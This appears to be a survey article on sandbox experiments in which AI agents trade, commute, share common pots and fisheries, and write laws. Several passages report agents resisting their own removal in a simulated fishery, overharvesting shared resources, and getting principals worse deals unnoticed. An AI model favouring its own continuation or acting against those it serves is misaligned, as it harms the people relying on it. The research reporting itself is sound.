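# Small sandbox experiments for mixed human and AI societies: shared resources, courts, shutdown disputes and measuring outcomes

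## What a sandbox for humans and AI agents is

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, such as reading a message, looking something up, negotiating a price and paying. A sandbox, or testbed, is a bounded setting with set rules where researchers let these agents interact with one another or with people, record what happens and try to contain any harm. In 2025 and 2026, research teams built sandboxes in the form of markets, road networks, fisheries and small towns to learn what groups do when their members share something scarce, quarrel, keep secrets or face being switched off. Lawyers also use the word "sandbox" for the regulatory sandboxes of the EU's AI Act, the subject of The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, in which firms test a new AI system under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market.

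### A market in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a sandbox in the form of a week-long flea market, which the company opened in December 2025 for 69 volunteers among the employees of its San Francisco office. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for 69 separate agents and gave each one $100 to spend.

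The agents met in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Software picked them in random order, and each agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. Once trading began, nobody could step in, even to approve a purchase. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met to exchange the goods, and one found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

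### The parts of a sandbox

Project Deal has the six parts that any sandbox needs. The participants were the agents and the employees they acted for. The resources were the goods and the $100 budgets. The permitted actions were posting, offering and closing. The rules determined who could act when and what followed from an action, in this case a real exchange of property. Enforcement is whatever makes participants keep to the rules, and here the software did much of this by assigning turns. The log recorded the postings, offers and prices, and without it Anthropic could have reported little about what happened.

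A sandbox designer can enforce a rule by having the software block the forbidden act, or by leaving the act possible and penalizing it. Blocking is tidy, but it gives no evidence on whether an agent would have obeyed the rule, because the agent had no way to break it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave a similar list for human institutions in her Nobel lecture *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). An action situation, as she called it, consists of the actors, the positions they hold, the actions open to them, the information they have, the outcomes they jointly affect, the way actions lead to outcomes, and the costs and benefits. Of these, the six parts above leave only information implicit. Information mattered in Project Deal, where Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and told nobody which one would lead to real exchanges. With such a list, an experimenter can change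 one entry, hold the others fixed, and trace a change in behaviour to its cause.

*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform where researchers build experiments from stages, such as a chat, survey, election or payout, and choose people, AI agents or both as participants. The researcher can watch each call to an AI model, pause an agent during a session, and download the settings and transcripts afterwards. Over twelve months of public use, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments with 9,195 participants.

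### Who takes part

What researchers can learn from a sandbox depends first on who makes the choices in it. Some studies put people and agents together, and only these study a mixed society. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, people and agents shared two roads, and the people increasingly took the one the agents avoided. Researchers could not have found that adjustment by studying all-human and all-agent groups separately, or estimated it by averaging the two. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of agents in groups that repeatedly played a description game, and the groups did not change steadily in one direction as that proportion rose. Mixed studies are laborious to run because people have to be online at the same time and, as Qian and colleagues point out, one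 person who drops out can spoil the whole group's data.

Experiments with only AI agents require little human labour. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports 108 sessions of ten agents each, which tested 36 combinations of conditions three times each. Such experiments can establish how a given model behaves under given instructions and whether a new rule changes that behaviour. They can also prove that a failure is possible, since one clear case is enough. They cannot establish what people would do in the same situation. Qian and colleagues call such simulations valuable testbeds that nonetheless "remain detached from human behavior". A multi-vendor population, which mixes models from several developers, has the same limitation because it still includes no people.

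In a third design, each agent acts on behalf of an absent principal, a person or organisation that lives with the result. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, argues that such agents should be judged by whether they advance their principals' economic interests, not by whether they bargain like humans. It compares each negotiation with a theoretical equilibrium, roughly the result that fully rational bargainers would reach given what each side knows. This comparison shows when an agent created value, gave value away to the other side, or destroyed it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal.

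Project Deal shows the weakness of measuring outcomes by asking the principals. In two of its four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, at the time Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Among items that sold in at least two of the markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus agent obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. But the employees rated the fairness of deals almost the same, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale with 4 as the neutral middle. The people with the weaker agent got worse prices and mostly could not tell. The finding that such a gap can go unnoticed is more robust than the size of the gap, which may not carry over to other places because the participants were Anthropic volunteers trading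 with colleagues in a friendly market.

People may dislike delegation for other reasons. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments on a shared risk in which participants' gains were very unequal and most participants said they would rather have played themselves. A study can also reproduce the relation between principal and agent without human traders. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) used AI agents on both sides of the market and left markets with human traders to later work.

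### Two basic games

Many sandboxes build on one of two games, one about common-pool resources and the other about public goods. It is hard to exclude anyone from using either. When one person uses a common-pool resource, less is left for the rest; Ostrom's examples include fisheries, forests and groundwater. A public good, such as fire protection, does not shrink with use, but it is hard to get anyone to pay for it.

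The common-pool game needs three quantities: a stock, a rate of regrowth and a harvest. Suppose four boats fish a lake that can hold 120 tonnes, and whatever they leave behind grows by half before the next season:

next stock = 1.5 × (stock − total harvest), up to a maximum of 120

If each boat takes 10 tonnes, 80 remain and grow back to 120, so the boats can repeat this catch indefinitely. If each takes 20, only 40 remain, and they grow to 60 by the next season. If the boats then go back to 10 each, 20 tonnes remain and grow to 30, and another season at 10 each empties the lake. Each boat still has a reason to take more, because it keeps all of any extra tonne it catches. The lake has 1.5 tonnes less the next season, but if the boats share that season's fish equally, the boat that took the extra tonne loses only 0.375 of a tonne.

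In the public goods game the players give to a pot instead of taking from a stock. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version that has become standard. Each of n players receives y tokens and secretly decides how many of them, g, to put into a common project. Player i then earns

πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

where a is the return to each player on every token in the pot. The game is a dilemma whenever a is less than 1 and n × a is more than 1. Fehr and Gächter had four players with 20 tokens each and set a at 0.4. That amounts to multiplying the pot by 1.6 and splitting it four ways: a token given returns 0.4 to the giver and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four give everything, each ends with 32 tokens. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. And if three give everything while the fourth gives nothing, the fourth earns 44 and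 the other three 24 apiece. Whatever the others do, a player who cares only about tokens does best to give nothing.

Real players gave more than that at first, but their contributions fell, and in the tenth and last round between 53 and 75 percent of them gave nothing. Fehr and Gächter then added a way to punish. After each round, players saw what the others had given and could assign them punishment points, each of which removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost thirty. With this option, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment. Standard theory predicted no change, because purely selfish players would never pay to punish.

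Small changes to the formula produce a different game under the same name. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, the pot triples and ten agents split it, so a giver gets back 0.3 of each token. The agents also contribute a share of their current wealth, whereas the 1999 players received a fresh 20 tokens every round. Ten equally rich agents who all gave everything would triple their wealth each round. If those agents gave at a lower rate than the 1999 players, it would therefore prove little about how agents differ from people.

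### From the commons laboratory to the simulated town

The laboratory work behind these games tested political theory's assumption that people with a strong temptation to break a promise cannot commit to keeping it unless an outside power enforces it. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner let groups of people harvest from a common pool under three sets of rules. Some could talk to one another, some could pay to sanction one another, and some could talk once and then sanction. Summarizing this line of research in her Nobel lecture, Ostrom reported that people harvest too much when they are isolated and anonymous, and that letting them talk reduces overharvesting and raises their joint earnings. Standard game theory had predicted no such effect, because nothing forces people to do what they agreed to.

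The results are also credible partly because the experiments built on each other. Fehr and Gächter noted that players in the 1992 experiments stayed in the same groups for an unknown number of rounds and could acquire reputations, so punishing a greedy player might benefit them later. They removed that motive, in some sessions by reshuffling the groups every round, and people still punished. Ostrom reports in her overview *Why Do We Need Laboratory Experiments in Political Science?* (2008) that researchers at other universities replicated key designs from her group in Indiana.

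A second line began in 2023, when Joon Sung Park and colleagues populated a small simulated town with "generative agents", characters whose words and daily plans came from a language model. They wanted to see whether the characters would seem believable, and they did. Later projects gave agents real tools and much more time. The AI Village started with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 agents working eight. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Emergence World, a simulated town that AI agents govern, belongs to the same line. The month-long village of Edge Esmeralda brought personal agents in among human residents.

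### What a good testbed needs

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, lists five requirements for a testbed. It should run at a realistic scale, with enough agents and enough variety among their tools and knowledge. It should have fidelity, meaning that it captures how the most advanced agents behave instead of replacing them with crude abstractions. It should also be externally valid, safe, and reproducible, so that different teams can compare methods. For external validity, the Foundation wants a principled account of when a result from the sandbox should and should not be trusted outside it, which is a stricter standard than general realism.

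No design satisfies all five at once. Scale and fidelity draw on the same budget, because every decision by a frontier model costs money. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests substituting distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate large ones. That could work, but only if the small model matches the large one on the behaviour under study. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, a warning locked the main model's agents onto one road, but it did not fully lock agents from two other model families, or the main model's agents when they reasoned at length before answering.

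Realism is also hard to combine with reproducibility. Kozobarich describes the AI Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. Its agents keep memory files, condense them as they grow, and later act on the condensed version, so each week depends on what happened by chance in earlier weeks. Nobody can rerun it with one detail changed. Anthropic could do something close to that with its four parallel markets, and found that the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. A single market would have given Anthropic no second price to compare. Human participants make repetition harder still, because an experimenter can't reset them like agents. Fehr and Gächter had to reverse the order of their conditions in some sessions to check whether experience with one had affected behaviour in the other.

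The conflict between safety and external validity is about how much events inside the sandbox can influence the world outside, and the reverse. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this permeability. The paper discusses whole economies of trading agents, some built deliberately and others emerging unplanned as firms adopt agents. It cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off, and warns that a similar crash in a permeable agent economy could spread to everyone else. But it also argues that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, since agents must at some point deal with people and ordinary businesses. One partial barrier it considers is a separate currency for agents, which people could exchange for money only under supervision.

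The idea also applies to small experiments. When ten agents play for tokens that buy nothing, no harm can spread, but nobody has anything at stake. Project Deal used people's real wishes and traded real property, with a budget of $100 per person to limit the damage. In its worst reported accident, someone ended up with a second snowboard. Tomašev and colleagues expect that high-risk sectors may require agents to pass through an impermeable sandbox first. They add that no single actor controls permeability in a whole economy, because it results from everyone's choices. The team that runs a small sandbox does control it and can increase it gradually.

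## People and AI agents sharing roads and a common pot

The road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues had very little effect outside the sandbox. Nobody actually drove, and the only real stake was a bonus of at most £2, which grew as a participant's own average travel time fell. The experiment is valuable because it compared groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixed groups playing the same game.

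### Two roads and a warning

Every morning, N commuters choose between two identical roads. If n of them take a road, the journey on it lasts

travel time = 20 + 80 × n/N minutes

A nearly empty road takes about 20 minutes, a road with everyone on it takes 100, and an even split gives everyone 60. Road capacity resembles a common-pool resource because each driver leaves less of it for the rest. But unlike a fish stock, it recovers fully by the next morning, however badly people used it the day before. Private and common interests also coincide at the even split, so greed is not the reason if a group does badly in this game. That split gives the lowest average time, and no driver can shorten their trip by switching roads alone.

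The all-AI groups had 50 agents, each a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Each agent read the rules, its own last five journeys and a daily traffic broadcast, and the researchers varied only the broadcast. Without a broadcast, nearly every agent changed roads every morning, so most of the traffic moved back and forth between roads and the average journey took 96 minutes. A report of the previous day's travel times cut the average to 71 minutes, and a tip that only named the less crowded road cut it to 64. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes.

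The warning kept its own prediction from coming true. Agents that expected the others to follow the tip stayed on the crowded road, so the other road remained almost empty and the next broadcast named it again. About 96 percent of the agents ended up on the same road. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent that switched alone to the emptier road would have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26. Few did, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds. In a sample of the agents' one-sentence explanations, 89 percent mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These explanations fit the pattern, though they may not show how a model reached its choice.

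The same warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw yesterday's travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five agents warned and 95 with all 20 warned. Travel times alone drew too many agents, about 70 percent, to the emptier road, and a few warned agents that avoided it made the split more even. Warning all 20 made trips longer because they all responded the same way. A newer model can have the same problem. At its default reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna kept choosing one road after the bare tip, and trips averaged 92 minutes.

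For the all-human groups, Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people through the online research platform Prolific and put them in 12 rooms of 20 for 40 rounds. Six rooms saw travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. Both sets of rooms averaged about 62 minutes, the result expected if all 20 people chose their road by coin toss. In the rooms with the warning, 96 of the 119 people who answered said the broadcast had influenced them moderately or strongly. Some participants usually took the advertised road, others usually avoided it, and most kept to their habit throughout the session. Among 100 GPT agents in groups of the same size, 98 took the advertised road less than a tenth of the time.

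This variety among people may have had the same effect as the partial warning had among agents, though the design cannot show that it caused the balance. Another weakness of the comparison is that only the agents were prompted to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The prompt may therefore have produced some of their second-guessing. That part would be a scaffolding artefact, meaning behaviour that comes from the set-up but that an observer mistakes for the agent's own choice.

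### What people did when agents joined them

The mixed experiment used 24 new rooms of 20 seats and 240 people in total. Each room had 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents. Everyone saw the tip and the warning for 40 rounds. The researchers told the people that some players were AI, but not how many or which ones. The agents' prompts did not mention that people were playing.

In the table below, imbalance is the average distance between a road's share of the traffic and one half. It is 0 when the roads carry equal traffic and 0.5 when everyone uses one road. The first and last rows come from the separate all-human and all-AI groups that saw the same message.

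| Agents among 20 players | Imbalance | People choosing the advertised road | Minutes per journey, people | Minutes per journey, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 51% | 61.8 | – |
| 5 | 0.07 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 |
| 20 | 0.47 | – | – | about 96 |

The agents avoided the advertised road in mixed rooms too, and the people moved onto it. Imbalance was lower in all three kinds of mixed room than it would have been if people and agents had behaved as they did in their separate groups (about 0.11, 0.23 and 0.35).

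Ezaki and colleagues report that imbalance grew with the share of agents, and their registered analysis supports this by comparing the rooms with 15 agents to those with five. Almost all of the increase came between 10 agents and 15. If the agents all take the same road, ten people can balance ten agents by taking the other one, but five people can only bring the split to 15 to 5. That gives an imbalance of 0.25, with travel times of 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people. The actual rooms came close to this, so the people could hardly have spread the traffic any better given what the agents did.

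Participants managed this without knowing how many of the players were AI. When asked at the end what percentage were, they guessed 63, 67 and 69 percent on average in rooms where the true figures were 25, 50 and 75 percent. They could see which road had been quicker and kept returning to it. In rooms with 15 agents, the share of people on the advertised road rose from 62 percent in the first few rounds to 95 percent in the last ten.

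The researchers caution that a room's composition depended on the order in which people arrived. They filled the rooms that needed the most people first, starting with those with five agents, then those with 10, then those with 15. People who arrive later or wait longer may differ from the rest. Four of the rooms with 15 agents failed to fill on the first attempt, and a server fault stopped two of the rooms with five, so the researchers completed these six after seeing earlier results. The registered test also treats eight sets of three rooms as independent, although several sets shared a recruitment period.

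Arrival order can hardly explain the high imbalance in rooms with 15 agents, because the agents' own choices forced most of it. It could partly explain why 65 percent of people took the advertised road in one kind of room and 91 percent in another. It doesn't explain the rise within a session well, since the same people changed their behaviour as they played, and rooms with five agents showed no such rise between the early and late rounds. Ezaki and colleagues ask for a replication on several days that randomly assigns waiting participants to rooms.

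The room average also doesn't show how differently people and agents fared. With 15 agents the average journey took 71 minutes, well below the 96 minutes of the all-AI groups, but the people did far better than at an even split and the agents far worse. The agents in this experiment weren't acting for anyone, so nobody actually lost time. If commuters let such agents choose their routes, they would lose time to the benefit of those who drove themselves, and a city that looked only at average travel times would miss this.

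### A pot with a disguised member

On the roads, people responded to what the group did, and their beliefs about its members were mostly wrong. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested directly whether it matters to people that one member of their group is an AI. They used the public goods game, played over ten rounds. Each of the four players received 100 tokens per round, and the pot grew by half before the players shared it equally. Three players were people and the fourth was a programmed bot. Some groups read that the bot was human and others that it was an AI. The bot followed one of three strategies: it gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

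In the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, the AI label did not predict how much the 236 participants contributed. Under either label, contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 over the ten rounds. The researchers had expected lower contributions in the groups with an AI label, because earlier work with pairs of players had often found that people cooperate less with machines. The group's previous behaviour did predict contributions. Each extra token that others had given in the last round was associated with about 0.14 more tokens from the participant, and each extra token in the participant's own last contribution with 0.28 more.

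A study can miss a difference that exists, so the researchers added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin, in this case five tokens. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens and the 90 percent interval stayed inside the margin, which is decent evidence against a large label effect. But the researchers had not registered the test or its margin in advance, and five tokens, though only 5 percent of the endowment, is about an eighth of the 41 tokens that groups typically gave.

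More surprisingly, the bot's strategy made no significant difference either. A bot that gave everything earned each player 37.5 tokens more per round than a bot that gave nothing, yet groups with the selfish bot did not give detectably less. The statistical model may partly explain this. It already accounts for what others gave in the previous round, presumably including the bot, so it can only detect an effect of the strategy beyond that. But the raw averages also overlapped. Players saw only the group's total after each round, which included two other people's contributions, so they could not tell whether a low total meant that the bot, one person or everyone had held back.

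This anonymous feedback is the study's main limitation, and Mutzner and colleagues present their result as conditional on it. Participants could not identify the AI-labelled player, so they could not treat it differently. The game also had no punishment or communication, and people were always in the majority, so we cannot tell from the result whether people would punish a free-riding AI more harshly than a free-riding colleague. The bot did not learn, argue or exploit anyone, so the experiment shows how people react to the word "AI" in a group but very little about how an AI agent behaves in one. The study also used deception, and 44 participants doubted the stated make-up of their group, although excluding them did not change the main findings.

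A smaller study suggests that labels matter more when a partner's conduct is visible. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each side gains by betraying a cooperative partner, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Participants played 50 rounds against each of three partners, labelled as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo. The label had a significant effect on most measures of cooperation. With two players, each knows exactly what the other did, which fits the idea that labels mattered less in the larger groups because contributions there were anonymous. But the two experiments differ in other ways. Each participant in the smaller study met all three labels in turn, which makes the labels hard to overlook, and 30 people is a small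 sample. Running the same public goods game with and without individual contributions on display would test the idea better than comparing these two studies.

### An AI system that hands out the resource

In both games so far, the AI was one player among several. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) put an AI in charge of the resource. Four people depended on a pool of at most 200 units. Each round, an allocator divided units among them, and each player decided how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grew by 40 percent and went back into the pool, and the game ended if the pool was empty. The pool could last indefinitely if everyone kept about 29 percent of each allocation, but any single player earned more in the short run by keeping more. The allocator in effect set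 quotas, so players could not harvest freely as fishers do.

The researchers first tried simple rules that mix two principles. With a pool of R units, player i receives

allocation = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player i's share of all units returned last round)

With w = 1, everyone receives the same amount regardless of what they returned, so selfish players benefit from what others return. With w = 0, each player receives a share strictly proportional to what they returned. This rewards giving, but a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and are permanently excluded. The third baseline used w = 0.5.

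Forty groups of people played under each rule, and both principles failed as expected. Only 5 percent of games under the equal rule reached round 40 with all four players still active, compared with 30 percent under the mixed rule. Under the proportional rule, 60 percent of games survived, but never with all four players. The proportional rule's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 (all hold the same) towards 1 (one holds everything), was just under 0.4. The equal rule's was only about 0.1 because its players were equally poor.

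The researchers then trained a neural network as the allocator through reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The reward was the total that players kept over the whole game. Training on people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers built virtual players by training other networks to imitate the moves people had made in 537 earlier games. Unlike a language model asked to act like a person, these virtual players learned from how people had played this particular game. New groups of people later behaved much as the virtual players had, even under allocation rules that were not used in the virtual players' training.

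The trained allocator learned to favour players who returned units and cut off those who did not when the pool was low, and to divide units more equally as the pool filled up. It typically shut defectors out for only one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. In the proportional games, a player's last return determined the next offer. Under the trained allocator, the link ran mostly from the offer to the next return, with a good offer followed by a good return.

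With 40 new groups of people, this policy produced a surplus that Koster and colleagues put at about 150 percent above the proportional rule's. The Gini coefficient was just over 0.2. Of the policy's games, 65 percent lasted to the end, and in 55 percent of those all four players were still active. The researchers had not trained the policy to promote equality, but equality was useful because players with nothing cannot replenish a pool.

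A network's policy is hard to explain to the people it governs, so the researchers wrote a simple imitation of it. They kept the formula above and let w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

The high exponent keeps the rule almost proportional until the pool is nearly full. At 180 units, w is only about 0.1. At 190 it is about 0.32, and at 200 everyone receives an equal share. Simulations had shown that if sharing started earlier, the players it brought back in received too little to take part properly.

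In a second experiment, groups under this formula earned about as much as groups under the trained allocator, and more equally. The researchers then retrained the allocator on more data and compared the two again, with 80 groups each. This time groups under the allocator earned more, but earnings were still more equal under the formula. Players clearly preferred the formula. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. But they had read how the formula would treat them when the pool was full or low, while players under the allocator had read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have preferred the formula partly because it had been explained to them.

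In case players had had too little time to learn how to exploit the allocator, a fourth experiment had groups play three games in a row, each with an uncertain end. Earnings grew from the first game to the third under the retrained allocator and fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions for that rule stated the 29 percent that would sustain the pool. Players could not talk, punish one another or agree on rules, which is how Ostrom's groups protected a commons. The experiments show that a good allocator can replace those means when people lack them, but they do not compare it with a group that has them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the allocator's task to networks of overlapping pools, where each pool's growth goes back to its own local group.

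### Fellow user, disguised member, allocator

The three roles give an AI very different amounts of power over what happens to people. An AI that shares the road can only take up space. People could see the result of its choices and take another road, and they profited when the agents all made the same mistake. The disguised AI in the public goods group had more influence on each person's earnings, but because feedback was anonymous, the others could not trace that influence or respond to it. The allocator determined how much each player had to work with. Players could see every allocation, but they could respond only by returning less, which also harmed the other players and put their own next allocation at risk.

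The experiments do not show that AI is better suited to one role than another, because each used a different kind of machine. The road agents were language models making their own choices, the bot followed a fixed script, and the allocator was a neural network trained for a single game. Success was also measured differently, since each road agent tried to shorten its own journey, while the allocator's designers rewarded it for the group's total earnings. An allocator with another goal would have had the same power to cut people off from the common pot.

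The allocator is also the role in which the researchers came closest to replacing the AI. Once they had worked out what the network was doing, a three-sentence rule that players could read did nearly as well as the network.

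## A simulated fishery whose AI agents write their own rules

All the participants in GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) are AI agents. They can talk, and in a 2026 extension they can also pass laws that the software enforces. Players in the allocator experiments could not talk or make their own rules.

### GovSim, the original fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language models can sustain a common-pool resource. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the software carries out all five decisions at once. It then publishes each agent's catch, and the agents discuss the month in a group chat. The remaining fish double, up to the ceiling of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.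 A run lasts at most 12 months.

Five agents that take 10 tons each leave 50, which double to 100, so they can repeat this catch indefinitely. If they take 12 each, 40 tons remain and recover only to 80. If they then go back to 10 each, they empty the lake within three months, much like the four boats in the earlier example. To repair the damage, they would have to cut their catch to 6 tons each for one month, which leaves 50 tons to double.

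The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in the fishery and in two scenarios with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for all 12 months in 53.3 percent of its runs, while most of the smaller models destroyed it in the first month. The fishery was the easiest of the three scenarios, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept it alive in every run. But a group can get a perfect survival score by fishing very little. GPT-4o's agents caught an average of only 71 tons each, compared with 109 for GPT-4-turbo's and a sustainable maximum of 120. *Kant-Q* (2026) reports that simple trained learners reached that maximum on the same lake.

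Talking helped the agents, as it had helped the people in Ostrom's experiments. Without the group chat, the more successful models overused the resource by 22 percent. Piatti and colleagues also told the agents, in one sentence added to their memory, that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average. They attribute the gain to a form of moral reasoning in which the agents ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also supplied the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to calculate it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

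Agents in GovSim could not enforce their agreements. When a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. The other agents could argue with the newcomer but could not limit its catch.

### How a proposal becomes law

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets AI agents write their own rules for a simulated fishery. In this simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish per round to survive. An agent that catches less must make up the difference from its savings. If it can't, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

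After the harvest and a discussion, an agent may propose one law, written as a short Python program. The program can read the state of the lake and each agent's past catch. It can change catch limits, the penalty for exceeding them, the agents' savings, a common treasury and the list of members, but not the fish stock.

The software then runs the proposal on a copy of the current game. A proposal fails if the code breaks, if it creates or destroys resources, if it sets a catch limit that would force an agent below 7 tons, or if it leaves no members. It may remove some members. The agent that wrote the proposal sees what went wrong and gets up to two attempts to fix it.

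A valid proposal goes to a majority vote. Voters see its name and author, a one-sentence summary written by the same AI model that plays the agents, and a list of what changed in the trial run. If the trial run removed an agent, the ballot names that agent as removed from the game. Voters do not see the code. Once a law passes, the software runs it at the start of every later round until the agents amend or repeal it. The same checks undo any forbidden change each time the law runs.

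Somebody has to interpret rules written in ordinary language before a simulation can enforce them. Rehm argues that whoever designs that interpretation also decides which institutions are possible. Writing laws as code solves this problem and gives the agents more freedom, though the experimenter still chooses which quantities a law can affect.

The trial run can also miss errors, because it tests a law only against the current state of the game. In one run the agents passed a law to top up poor members' savings, but its author had forgotten to deduct the money from the treasury. The law passed the check because nobody was then poor enough to trigger a payment. Whenever a payment did fall due, the software cancelled it for creating resources out of nothing. In another run, a comment in the code described a fair lottery to decide who would leave, but the code ranked agents by how long they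 had been in the game.

### Three levels of scarcity

Rehm ran the game with eight models from four providers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. All five agents in a run used the same model. Each model played five runs with lawmaking and five without it at each level of scarcity, so every percentage below is based on 40 runs. A run counts as intact if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves.

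| Regime | Capacity of the lake | Final sustainable catch | Need of five agents | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking raised the intact rate by 22.5 percentage points under abundance, but the evidence for this gain is suggestive at best. The p-value is 0.035 for the test on its own and 0.211 after correcting for the six such tests Rehm ran. The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no intact runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

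The advantage disappeared under both duress and fatal scarcity. Rehm designed the duress condition so that all five agents can just survive if they save the surplus from the early rounds for the later ones, which means that a lake too poor to feed everyone does not fully explain the loss. Even under fatal scarcity, a catch of 28 tons is exactly enough for four agents, yet on average fewer than one of the five was alive at the end, with or without laws.

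"Intact" is also a generous word. It rules out starvation, but a group that votes out some of its members still qualifies.

### What the agents did when not all could survive

The agents often proposed removing members but almost never approved it. Under fatal scarcity with ordinary voting, they voted on 118 laws whose trial run showed that at least one agent would be removed, and passed two. Ninety-one of the 118 would have removed two or more agents at once. Agents that would have been removed voted yes 6 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those that would have stayed.

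One of the two laws that passed removed four of the five agents, including the agent that wrote it. Three of those four voted for it. The remaining agent reached the last round. This was the only intact run of the 40.

Agents that wrote removal laws usually set a general criterion and learned whom it applied to only from the trial run. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B then voted for their own law 85 percent of the time if it applied to another agent, and 3 percent of the time if it applied to themselves.

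Laws got more support when they would remove somebody only later. Rehm tested this outside the game with a law from one of the runs, which removes any agent whose catch and savings fall short of 7 tons once the stock is low enough. When the stock threshold was set so that the law would remove an agent at once, and the ballot named that agent, 8 percent of votes were in favour. When the law would remove an agent only if the stock fell to 10 tons, 55 percent were. Two thirds of the voters on the second version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it.

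Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more to these agents than their ethical beliefs, but the two versions also differ in substance. One removes an agent today, and the other does so only if the lake's fish stock nearly collapses. In the live games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim but only 24 of the 66 that did not, so an agent could sensibly prefer a law that names no one. A better test of form kept the later threshold and added a line naming the agent who would be removed. Approval dropped from 55 to 33 percent. In a follow-up, naming an agent cut support for removal by 39 points when the voter was the one named and by 6 points when another agent was named.

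To test self-sacrifice, Rehm used a simpler ballot on a law that removes one named agent. In this test's version of fatal scarcity, the lake holds 56 tons for all 12 rounds and can supply at most 364 tons in total. Five agents need 420 tons and four need 336, so removing one agent lets the other four survive. Agents accepted their own removal on 34 percent of these ballots, compared with 4 percent when fish were abundant. Acceptance under fatal scarcity rose to 91 percent when the prompt began with a paragraph on communal duty and fell to 2.5 percent when it began with one on self-interest.

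The communal paragraph called removing members a virtue and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, and Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. Each vote was also a single call to a model with no history of play. The 91 percent therefore does not show a willingness to die for the group. Someone who saw the votes under only one of the two prompts would confidently misjudge the agents' character. A note that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning also cut support for removing another agent by 28 points, compared with only 10 points for a note that the removed agent would not survive.

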